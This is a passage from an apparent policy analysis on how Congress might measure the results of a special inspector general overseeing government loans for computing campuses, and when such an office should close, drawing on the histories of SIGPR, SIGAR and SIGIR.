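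The calculation leaves out some benefits, such as better prices for the land and for the Defense Department's computing, and a warning to Congress before it approves similar deals. It also leaves out the time that companies and agencies would spend answering auditors. It is hard to say whether the omitted benefits outweigh that time.

Even an office that easily passed this test might have no results to show. If ten deals each had an independent 20 per cent chance of default, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that none defaulted. In practice, defaults would be correlated because a fall in demand for computing would hurt many borrowers at once. This makes both zero defaults and several defaults more likely.

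Congress could therefore require the office to report separately its cash received, court orders, cancelled spending and reductions in expected loss. For the collateral finding, the office would report $48 million of expected loss avoided and no cash. The auditors should record their estimates of default and recovery when they make each recommendation, and GAO could later compare those estimates with what happened. Ten deals are too few for good statistics, but written forecasts would make it harder for the office to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

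### When the office should close

A fixed closing date is simple and limits the cost, but it can arrive before cases are finished, as SIGPR's did. Senator Joni Ernst backed two bills to give SIGPR five more years, and neither got a floor vote. Eric Radwick, one of its senior agents, wrote afterwards that some of the unfinished cases "will fade away, their perpetrators not facing consequences."

SIGAR also left work unfinished when it closed on a fixed date. The Defense Department had overstated its spending on the Afghan security forces by $2.9 billion to $9.1 billion and still had not corrected the accounts. The Pentagon's inspector general, who found the error, can still press for a correction.

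Congress could instead close the office once agencies have spent a set share of the money. This rule suits grants and construction contracts better than loans, whose losses often come after the last payment to the borrower. In the earlier example, an office that closed when the company had drawn 80 per cent of its guaranteed loans would shut at month 18, two months before the failure.

Tying closure to the end of the last loan fits the risk best, but could keep an expensive office open for decades. The solution is to shrink the office as its work changes, and it can probably let most of its auditors go before its investigators. SIGAR's last quarterly report lists five financial audits that found a total of $214,474 in questioned costs, while the office was spending about $5.5 million a quarter. In the same quarter, Edelman pleaded guilty in a case that SIGAR had begun investigating in 2018.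 A fifth of SIGIR's convictions came in its last 14 months, when the total rose from 72 in July 2012 to 90 at closing.

If the example campus had 15-year loans, an office that stayed at full size would cost $375 million. An office that spent $25 million a year for five years and then kept a core team for $5 million a year would cost $175 million. If that smaller cost were spread over ten such deals, the office would have to reduce expected losses by 4 per cent to break even. The core team would check the collateral and the borrowers' accounts, and the law could let the office hire again as soon as a borrower missed a payment.

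The office should close a year after the last borrower repays or, if there is a default, a year after the government finishes selling the collateral. Any cases still open should go to a named standing inspector general, along with the money and staff to finish them.
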